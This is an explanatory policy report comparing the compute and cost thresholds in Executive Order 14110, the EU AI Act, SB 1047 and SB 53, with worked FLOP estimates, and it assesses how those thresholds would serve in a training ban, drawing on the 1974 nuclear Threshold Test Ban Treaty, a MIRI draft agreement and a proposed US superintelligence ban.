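# Compute and cost thresholds in EO 14110, the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53, and their reuse in a training ban

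## What do the four instruments regulate, and how is training compute measured?

A compute threshold is a legal line that separates AI models by the amount of computation a developer used to make them. Lawmakers began using such thresholds in 2023, when they wanted rules for the most capable models but had no agreed way to measure capability. Computation is easier to measure, and developers can usually predict it before work starts. Models made with more of it have also tended to be more capable and more expensive. Four legal texts use compute thresholds: Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023; the European Union's AI Act; and two California bills, SB 1047 of 2024 and SB 53 of 2025. As of December 2026, only the AI Act and SB 53 are in force.

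All four instruments set duties for models above a threshold, such as reporting, testing and publishing safety plans. They use different names for these models, including "frontier model" and "dual-use foundation model". This report uses SB 1047's term, "covered model", for all of them. Some people want governments to temporarily halt the training of the most powerful models. A law that did so would have to define which training it forbids, and its drafters would probably start from definitions that developers and regulators already know.

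### Operations, and operations per second

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the arithmetic that adjusts them. A single addition or multiplication in that arithmetic is a floating-point operation, or FLOP (floating point is the format in which computers usually hold fractions and very large numbers). The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines the term as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Read literally, "assignment" would include storing a number, which the usual estimates leave out. Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations.

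FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip or a data centre. The abbreviations are similar, and specialists confuse them too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, gives the unit of the American thresholds as "floating-point operations per second". If that were the unit, the laws would regulate the speed of a computer, regardless of what its owner did with it.

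The executive order used both quantities. Its threshold for models was 10^26 operations. It also had a reporting duty for computing clusters, meaning machines in one data centre with fast links between them, and the threshold for those was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that just met that threshold would need a million seconds at full speed, a little under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same run would take 29 days. A slower cluster can perform as many operations by running for longer, so a limit on speed alone does not limit training compute.

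### Where the compute goes

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text that has been split into word fragments called tokens. After every batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. Pre-training took nearly all the compute used to train the models that drafters had in mind in 2023.

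Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Writing out the attempts also takes compute, and developers have put a growing share of their budgets into this stage. Both stages are modifications, meaning further training of an existing model.

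Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model may need little compute of its own even though its abilities come from a model that needed a great deal. The four texts differ in how they specify which stages count toward the compute total. SB 53, for example, lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the definition itself. Article 51 of the AI Act refers only to a "cumulative amount" of computation, and a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

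### Two ways to estimate a run

The common shortcut, which OpenAI researchers popularised in 2020, needs only the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, in particular those that grow with the length of the text the model handles at once. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. In reinforcement learning, writing out an attempt takes about two operations per parameter and token instead of six.

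Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an old model by now, but Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and well under the American threshold of 10^26. Each token took about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, so the run passed 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through, and would have needed about 41 trillion to pass 10^26. Meta could have calculated both token counts before training began, because developers choose the model's size and the amount of data in advance, though they sometimes extend a run.

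The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The factor of 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work, since they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, whose peak is about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the number format Meta mainly used, and utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, the product is 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 15 per cent above the other estimate. Restarts and later training stages may explain the gap. Llama 3.1 405B is far enough from both thresholds that the gap doesn't matter, but a gap of that size could determine whether American law applied to a run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

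Training compute is harder for an outsider to estimate than for the developer. Inspectors may be able to learn how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran, because chips and electricity use leave traces, but they mostly have to guess utilisation, which the developer knows. Someone with only Meta's chip-hours and the chip's peak speed would get an upper bound of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and so could not rule out that Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the American threshold.

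### The four instruments

Executive Order 14110 directed federal agencies and relied on an older statute, the Defense Production Act, to impose requirements on companies. It told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report if they were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a dual-use foundation model, which broadly meant a large general model that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. The reports had to describe current and planned training, the protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. The threshold of 10^26 operations applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented machines for training runs of this size. President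 Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A federal order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for giving the government access to models before release, as CSIS notes.

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also place models below the threshold in this class.

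The provider of a model in that class must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it must also evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the powers listed in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can demand information and access to the model, require risk mitigation, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market. But its AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance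 dialogues, and most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that spells out the duties.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left these rules almost untouched. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes the definition of safety components and adds two definitions for smaller companies, but leaves the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and it marks none in Article 51. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's list of the eight main changes, includes nothing on the threshold or the systemic-risk duties. In the chapter on general-purpose models, the rewording shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concerns who assesses codes of practice. The Commission now does this after consulting a board of member-state representatives,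 whereas the AI Office and the board previously did it together. The amendment's best-known effect, a delay until December 2027 or later, applies to high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or policing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect enforcement against model providers.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its main duties would have applied before a developer began training a covered model. According to AGORA's archive copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the developer would first have needed protection against cyberattack, a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training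 run. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 53, also by state senator Scott Wiener, is much less demanding. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.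 Developers with annual revenues above $500 million, including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using their models internally. These large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation; the penalty clause does not mention smaller ones.

SB 53 is based on the view that governments do not yet know enough to prescribe safety measures. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing the law, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to produce evidence. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check the claims. They add that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so its definitions matter outside California. Within the state, it remains the only law of its kind. In *California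 State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) finds that neither of two newer California statutes on AI auditing requires developers to undergo an audit.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Revoked January 2025 | In force | Vetoed September 2024 | In force |
| Name for a covered model | Dual-use foundation model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Covered model | Frontier model |
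| Threshold (operations) | Over 10^26; over 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Over 10^26, including later modifications by the developer |
| Money condition | None | None | Training cost over $100 million; fine-tuning cost over $10 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| Coverage below the threshold | No individual designation | Designation by the Commission | No individual designation | No individual designation |
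| Main duties | Reports to the Commerce Department | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Safeguards before training, assessment before release, audits | Published framework and transparency reports, incident reports |

The SB 1047 column gives the figures that would have applied until 2027, when a state agency could have replaced the compute numbers.

### No ban on training by size

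A pause on frontier training means that developers stop all training runs that would produce models at or beyond the current frontier, either for a set period or until some condition is met. People could still use existing models, and smaller runs could continue. The best-known call for a pause is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but it didn't specify a number of computing operations. A training ban is a law or treaty that enforces a pause by forbidding runs that meet a definition. Unlike the letter, it has to define the limit precisely enough for someone to tell whether a particular run is forbidden.

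None of the four instruments forbids a training run because of its size. Under the executive order, a company could have trained a model with 10^27 operations if it reported the work, and it can do so under SB 53 if it meets the duties to publish and report. The AI Act demands more, but a provider that evaluates its model and addresses the risks may train a model of any size. SB 1047 came closest to a prohibition, because it would have barred a developer from using or releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That bar depended on risk, and compute determined only which models it applied to. It also exempted use exclusively related to training or reasonable evaluation.

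Even the outright bans in EU law do not restrict training. The 2026 amendment prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but the ban applies only when a company puts a system on the market or somebody uses it. Under its recitals, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, providers may still develop the technical capability to generate images.

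The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations for new legislation that the state published in November 2026. The legislation would give the state two powers it does not have under SB 53. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and it could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

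## What changes when a threshold forbids training instead of triggering duties?

A threshold for reporting duties can be rough because its errors do little harm. If it covers a harmless model, the developer does unnecessary paperwork. If it misses a dangerous one, officials can often correct the mistake later by designating the model individually, as the European Commission can, or by lowering the threshold. Errors are more serious when a threshold forbids training. If it covers a harmless model, it stops a project on which a company may already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. If it misses a dangerous one, the training run produces weight files that people can copy or steal, and lowering the threshold afterwards does not delete them.

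An inequality makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose that runs of a certain size have a probability p of producing a dangerous model, that letting a dangerous run finish does harm H, and that blocking a harmless run loses benefits B. Forbidding runs of that size is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If a dangerous training run would do ten times as much harm as the benefit lost by banning a safe one, a ban is justified only when the chance that a run above the threshold is dangerous exceeds about 9 per cent. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, a 0.1 per cent chance is enough. A reporting duty burdens a safe run only with the cost of paperwork, so a small chance of danger can justify it, although reports also prevent less harm than a ban would. People who think AI could cause human extinction put the harm extremely high and therefore want a low threshold. Nobody has a good estimate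 of how likely a run using a given number of operations is to be dangerous.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the thresholds in the executive order and the AI Act in detail. Their paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, lists six useful features of training compute. Compute tracks risk at least roughly, and it is easy to measure. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without seeing the model's design. It is hard to circumvent, since a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. It also tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small companies and universities.

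Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting data. Lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk, but each of these links is imperfect. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

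They concluded that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold would undergo capability evaluations and risk assessments, and the results would determine which safety measures the developer must take. They wrote that cruder metrics should generally go with "less costly and less definitive requirements". One of their examples is an EU rule that requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create. The rule doesn't require them to close.

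Under a training ban, regulators can't follow the threshold with a closer look at the model, because capability evaluations need a trained model and the ban prevents it from existing. Heim and Koessler accepted some precautions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. A temporary pause could be seen as a very large precaution, but the evidence for lifting it would have to come from smaller models, existing models or theory, because nobody could test the banned models.

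Some of the other arguments also get weaker under a ban. Heim and Koessler were not very concerned about the exact method of measurement, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two amounted to only six months of growth. Under a ban, that growth stops and developers have a strong incentive to train right up to the limit, so the same error would decide whether many runs were legal. They also regarded better algorithms, which let developers reach a given capability with less compute, as natural progress rather than circumvention. That is reasonable for a reporting rule that regulators update from time to time. Under a ban with a fixed threshold, each improvement in algorithms would let developers legally build a more capable model, and after some years the ban might no longer limit capabilities.

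Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that they want to stop every frontier run because nobody can tell which ones are dangerous, so compute only has to show roughly where the frontier is. This is a much weaker claim than saying that compute measures risk, and it is probably good enough for a pause of a year or two. But it doesn't solve the problems of measuring compute and preventing evasion, and both matter far more under a ban than when a threshold only triggers duties.

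### Five tests for a prohibition

A definition that works in a training ban has to pass five tests:

1. Developers can know in advance whether the law forbids a planned run.
2. The prohibition applies before the run ends.
3. Outsiders can check whether a run is over the line.
4. Developers cannot get under the line by splitting a run or relabelling parts of it.
5. Developers cannot exempt themselves.

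SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, considering, among other things, how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how complicated that question is, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. These are aims for future amendments to SB 53, but they would be closer to requirements in a training ban.

Criminal law already requires, to some extent, that people be able to know in advance what is forbidden. Under the US Constitution's guarantees of due process, courts refuse to enforce a criminal statute as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide for themselves. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that punished contractors for paying less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality",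 because contractors could not determine the rate or the locality's boundaries. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical case of each crime and estimate its risk, and had no reliable way to do so.

Europe has a similar principle. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishment for acts that were not offences at the time, as does Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The European Court of Human Rights has inferred from Article 7 that the law must define offences clearly enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions, but it expects professionals to take legal advice. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), it found no violation in the conviction of a supermarket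 manager for selling products that French law reserved for pharmacies, although the legal definition of a medicine was unclear in borderline cases. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation, because companies can study the rules or ask the regulator, and they tolerate still more if the penalties are civil.

A limit of 10^26 operations would do well under both doctrines, since a developer can work out the compute of a planned run before buying any chips. Some uncertainty about what counts would remain, but a regulator could remove most of it by giving binding answers to developers who ask. A phrase like "unreasonable risk" is less safe. Courts accept "reasonable" in many criminal laws, but they usually apply it to something a defendant has already done. Under a training ban, they would have to apply it to a model that does not exist yet. Neither doctrine stops a legislature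 from passing a very broad ban, as long as the ban is clear.

**Timing.** SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which by itself describes a finished model. The law also covers developers who have started training and intend to use that much. A ban could do the same, but intentions are hard to verify. A developer who plans to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations and one who plans to continue to 3 × 10^26 may run the same program on the same machines for months, and inspectors could tell them apart only from documents or testimony. A ban could instead apply only once training exceeds the limit, but then a developer could lawfully train to 99 per cent of it, and inspectors would have to be watching at the right moment. A workable ban probably needs to require developers both to declare their plans before training and to stop at the limit.

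Under the existing laws, the developer normally supplies the compute figure and has only a moderate reason to misstate it. A ban would strengthen that reason, because an honest figure could end the project, so outside checks would matter more. Heim and Koessler pointed out that cloud companies can count operations without learning trade secrets, but this doesn't help when a developer owns its data centres. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours and peak speed can calculate an upper bound, which in the Llama 3.1 405B example was two and a half to three times the likely figure.

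**Splitting and relabelling.** SB 53 has no review criterion about evasion, perhaps because a developer that evades it mostly avoids paperwork. Evading a ban would let a developer carry out a project that is otherwise forbidden. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game, but they mean the compute a developer actually uses, while a ban depends on the compute that counts under the law. A company could train a model to just below the limit and have an affiliate continue the training under a new name. It could also move work into a stage that the definition leaves out, such as using an existing model to write training data, or describe part of the run as safety research.

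The relabelling problem arises in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a proposal for slowing AI down without a ban. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals, for example every two weeks, for an auditor to check. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it advances capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety, but they concede that it is "hard to give a crisp definition". They think the basic version of their scheme would fail against companies that wanted to cheat, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be impressive for a public disclosure, but for a company with enough chips to perform 10^27 operations in three months, 6 per cent is 6 × 10^25, six times the European threshold.

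**A training ban should not let developers exempt themselves.** A reporting law can give some weight to a developer's own view of its model, but under a ban, whoever decides on the exemption decides whether the run takes place. If the law excused every run that the developer reasonably believed to be safe, the compute limit would hardly matter, because developers tend to believe their own models are safe. Exemptions are still possible, but an independent body would have to grant them before the run, and the developer would have to make the case.

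Doing well on all five tests at once is hard. If the threshold is only a number, developers can easily tell in advance whether a run will cross it, but they can also easily avoid it by splitting the training into smaller runs. A clause that adds up all runs "forming part of the same project" makes splitting harder, but developers and courts then have to decide what a project is.

### A numerical ban from 1974

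Governments have used a numerical threshold as a ban before, for nuclear tests. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The number had no particular physical meaning. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a Soviet negotiator recalls that the delegation left the figure to the two leaders and expected around 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. A limit that allowed 1,000-kiloton tests would have been hard to defend to other countries.

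At first, each side had to estimate the other's yields from far away, with seismographs. The usual formula is

magnitude = a + b × log10(yield)

where b is around 0.75 and a depends on the rock. American scientists had calibrated the formula on their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs much of the seismic signal. The rock under the main Soviet site, at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and transmits the waves better, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude there. If the analyst's value of a is too low by only 0.23, the estimated yield doubles, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons looks like an unlawful one of 300.

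This became a political dispute. American officials disagreed for years about whether the Soviet Union was obeying the treaty's limit, even though the limit was an exact number. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper arguing against the treaty, American specialists estimated some Soviet tests at around 300 kilotons until 1977, when the Carter administration introduced a correction for the difference in rock that brought the same tests within the limit. The paper treats the correction as a way to avoid confronting Moscow, but the geological difference was real, and most seismologists came to accept some correction for it. The Reagan administration still told Congress in 1984 that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

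In its report on seismic monitoring, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, mainly examined how small an explosion the monitors could reliably detect and how accurately they could measure its yield. It also considered what stations inside the other country would add. Access to test sites did the most to settle the matter. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification in December 1990, more than sixteen years after the signing. The Arms Control Association lists the treaty's verification methods as including on-site inspections and hydrodynamic measurement, in which inspectors lay a cable in the ground close to the device and time how fast the shock wave crushes it. Seismic monitoring covered all tests with a planned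 yield above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit, so inspectors did not have to wait for a test near the limit.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. A compute ban could have a similar margin, since a run of 1.05 × 10^24 operations is hardly more dangerous than one of 10^24. If the margin also covered deliberate or frequent breaches, developers would treat the limit plus the margin as the limit.

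The treaty covered only weapons tests, so a country could also have evaded it by labelling a test as a peaceful explosion, which is physically much the same. Both countries had experimented with nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals. A companion treaty of 1976 therefore applied the 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion too, and capped the total for a group of explosions set off together at 1,500 kilotons.

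Training compute is in some ways easier to police than nuclear yield. A run lasts weeks or months, so inspectors have time to stop it, and a developer can halt at a chosen number of operations, whereas a weapon designer could only predict the yield. But seismographs around the world register a large explosion, while a data centre training a forbidden model looks from outside much like one running an existing model for customers. Inspectors also have to guess chip utilisation, a conversion factor similar to *a* in the seismic formula.

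### The MIRI draft agreement

Proposals for AI training bans are fairly recent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a worldwide moratorium, notes how few concrete drafts existed at the time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, published a much more detailed proposal in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent the creation of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

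Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The prohibition starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Meta would have reached it less than 3 per cent of the way through the Llama 3.1 405B run. Scher and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, as examples of models slightly above it.

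Heim and Koessler advised that, all else being equal, stricter requirements should go with higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues combine the strictest possible requirement with a very low threshold because they don't think all else is equal. They argue that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. In terms of the inequality above, H is so large that even a tiny p justifies a ban. They also expect algorithms to keep improving before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the limit would be more capable than today's models of that size, "potentially much more". They leave the numbers open to negotiation and later change.

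The draft sets a separate limit on post-training, the further training of a model after pre-training. This avoids two problems that a single limit on total compute would create for existing models, the best of which are already far above 10^24 operations. If their earlier training counted toward the limit, even a small correction to one of them would be illegal. Otherwise, a developer could add almost 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to a frontier model.

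To make the limits enforceable, the coalition would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24 (a lower-precision number format would roughly halve both times). The owner of one small cluster could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold undetected but would struggle to complete a forbidden run. Several owners could pool their machines, which is one reason the coalition would still need whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections.

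Scher and colleagues deal with algorithmic progress by restricting research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. They say these restrictions are narrow, but a researcher can calculate a training run's compute much more easily than they can judge whether a paper on, say, more efficient memory in language models "advances toward" superintelligence. Unlike the compute limit, the research limit does not clearly pass the test of knowability, but without it the compute limit would slowly lose its effect.

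The draft keeps total training compute as a criterion from the four instruments but drops the dollar thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53. The AI Act uses compute to presume high capability and lets the provider argue otherwise, whereas the draft uses it to forbid the run. The draft also requires approval before training, a stage at which SB 1047 would have required safeguards but no permission. The chip rule has a precedent in the executive order's reporting duty for computing clusters, although that duty began at a peak speed about 6,000 times that of 16 H100s.

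### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill combines a compute threshold with definitions based on what a system can do, and the two perform very differently on the five tests.

The compute threshold applies to a temporary pause on advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*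 (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The pause thus turns the EU AI Act's threshold into a prohibition, and because it ends only when the department is ready, Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department.

The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill's text, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that by the time they unveiled the bill, the definition covered only a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.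 Dropping "match" matters because current models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks. Under either definition, a developer would have to train and test a system to find out whether training it had been legal.

The most disputed clause concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen's opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's text. A precursor characteristic is anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system that displays any one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers and, according to Roll Call, helping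 to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Schlangen objects that this would outlaw the models people use today. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is strong against anyone who presents the bill as a pause, because a pause leaves existing models in use. It is weaker as a legal objection, because a clear ban on existing models would not be void for vagueness. A supporter could also reply that those models are part of the danger.

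The wording is a more serious problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Schlangen notes that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. More fundamentally, a developer cannot calculate before a run whether the resulting model will be able to deceive people. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence also has something in common with the clause the Supreme Court struck down in *Johnson*, because a court would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. The list of six traits reduces this problem but does not remove it.

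The penalties make the uncertainty worse. Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and Reason's article points out that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew the model might have a forbidden trait. This protects people who make honest mistakes. But it also discourages companies from testing their models for deception or hacking, because the results would be evidence of what they knew, and a company without such results could more easily plead ignorance.

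The capability clauses do cover some models that a compute limit would miss. If a developer distils a small model from a large one, or splits a run between two companies, the result may stay below 10^25 operations, but the bill still forbids a model that can hack into computers. That is a good reason to include such a clause in a ban, perhaps as a ground for ordering a developer to stop a particular project, with criminal penalties only for disobeying the order.

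Much of this language has a precedent in Executive Order 14110, whose definition of a dual-use foundation model named similar dangers and also covered models that someone could easily modify to have such abilities. But the order only required companies to report on such models, and they could rely on the number of operations to tell whether they had to. In the bill, the traits are grounds for prohibition whatever the model's training compute. The bill takes its threshold of 10^25 operations from the AI Act but leaves out the provider's chance to argue that a model above the threshold is not especially capable.

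## Why is the line 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in America, and which models does it catch?

The thresholds differ mostly because European negotiators wanted one that already covered the best models of 2023, so they chose 10^25, while the Biden administration chose 10^26, which no existing model had reached. Neither number came from an experiment showing that models become dangerous at a certain size.

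The obvious reference point for both thresholds was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, but outside estimates are about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one.

The American number predates the executive order. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for models that might have dangerous capabilities. Biden's order used the same number three months later without explaining it. No model on the market had crossed it by then, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation. A threshold above every existing model suits a duty to report planned training, because it lets the government learn about the next generation of models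 before companies finish them.

The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, in talks that began the day Google announced its Gemini models. The European Commission said then that 10^25 FLOP captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini. *Recital 111*, a passage in the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A threshold well above GPT-4 would have excluded the models that set that standard. The recital treats compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability. It calls for an "initial threshold" that officials should supplement with benchmarks and adjust as algorithms and hardware improve.

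A factor of ten sounds large, but the compute in the biggest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year, so the two thresholds were only about eighteen months apart:

log(10) ÷ log(4.6) ≈ 1.5 years

In practice the gap was a little longer, with almost two years between GPT-4, the first model known to exceed 10^25, and the first model known to exceed 10^26.

### The lower threshold for biological models

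The executive order had a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". This data consists of strings of letters representing the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model trained on it learns which sequences occur in nature and can propose new ones. That helps with designing medicines, and might also help with designing a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Training these models takes far less compute than training chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them.

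At 10^23, the threshold was close to the largest biological models of the time. ESM-2, a protein model from Meta with 15 billion parameters, had taken a little under 10^22 operations. A Chinese model called xTrimoPGLM had 100 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

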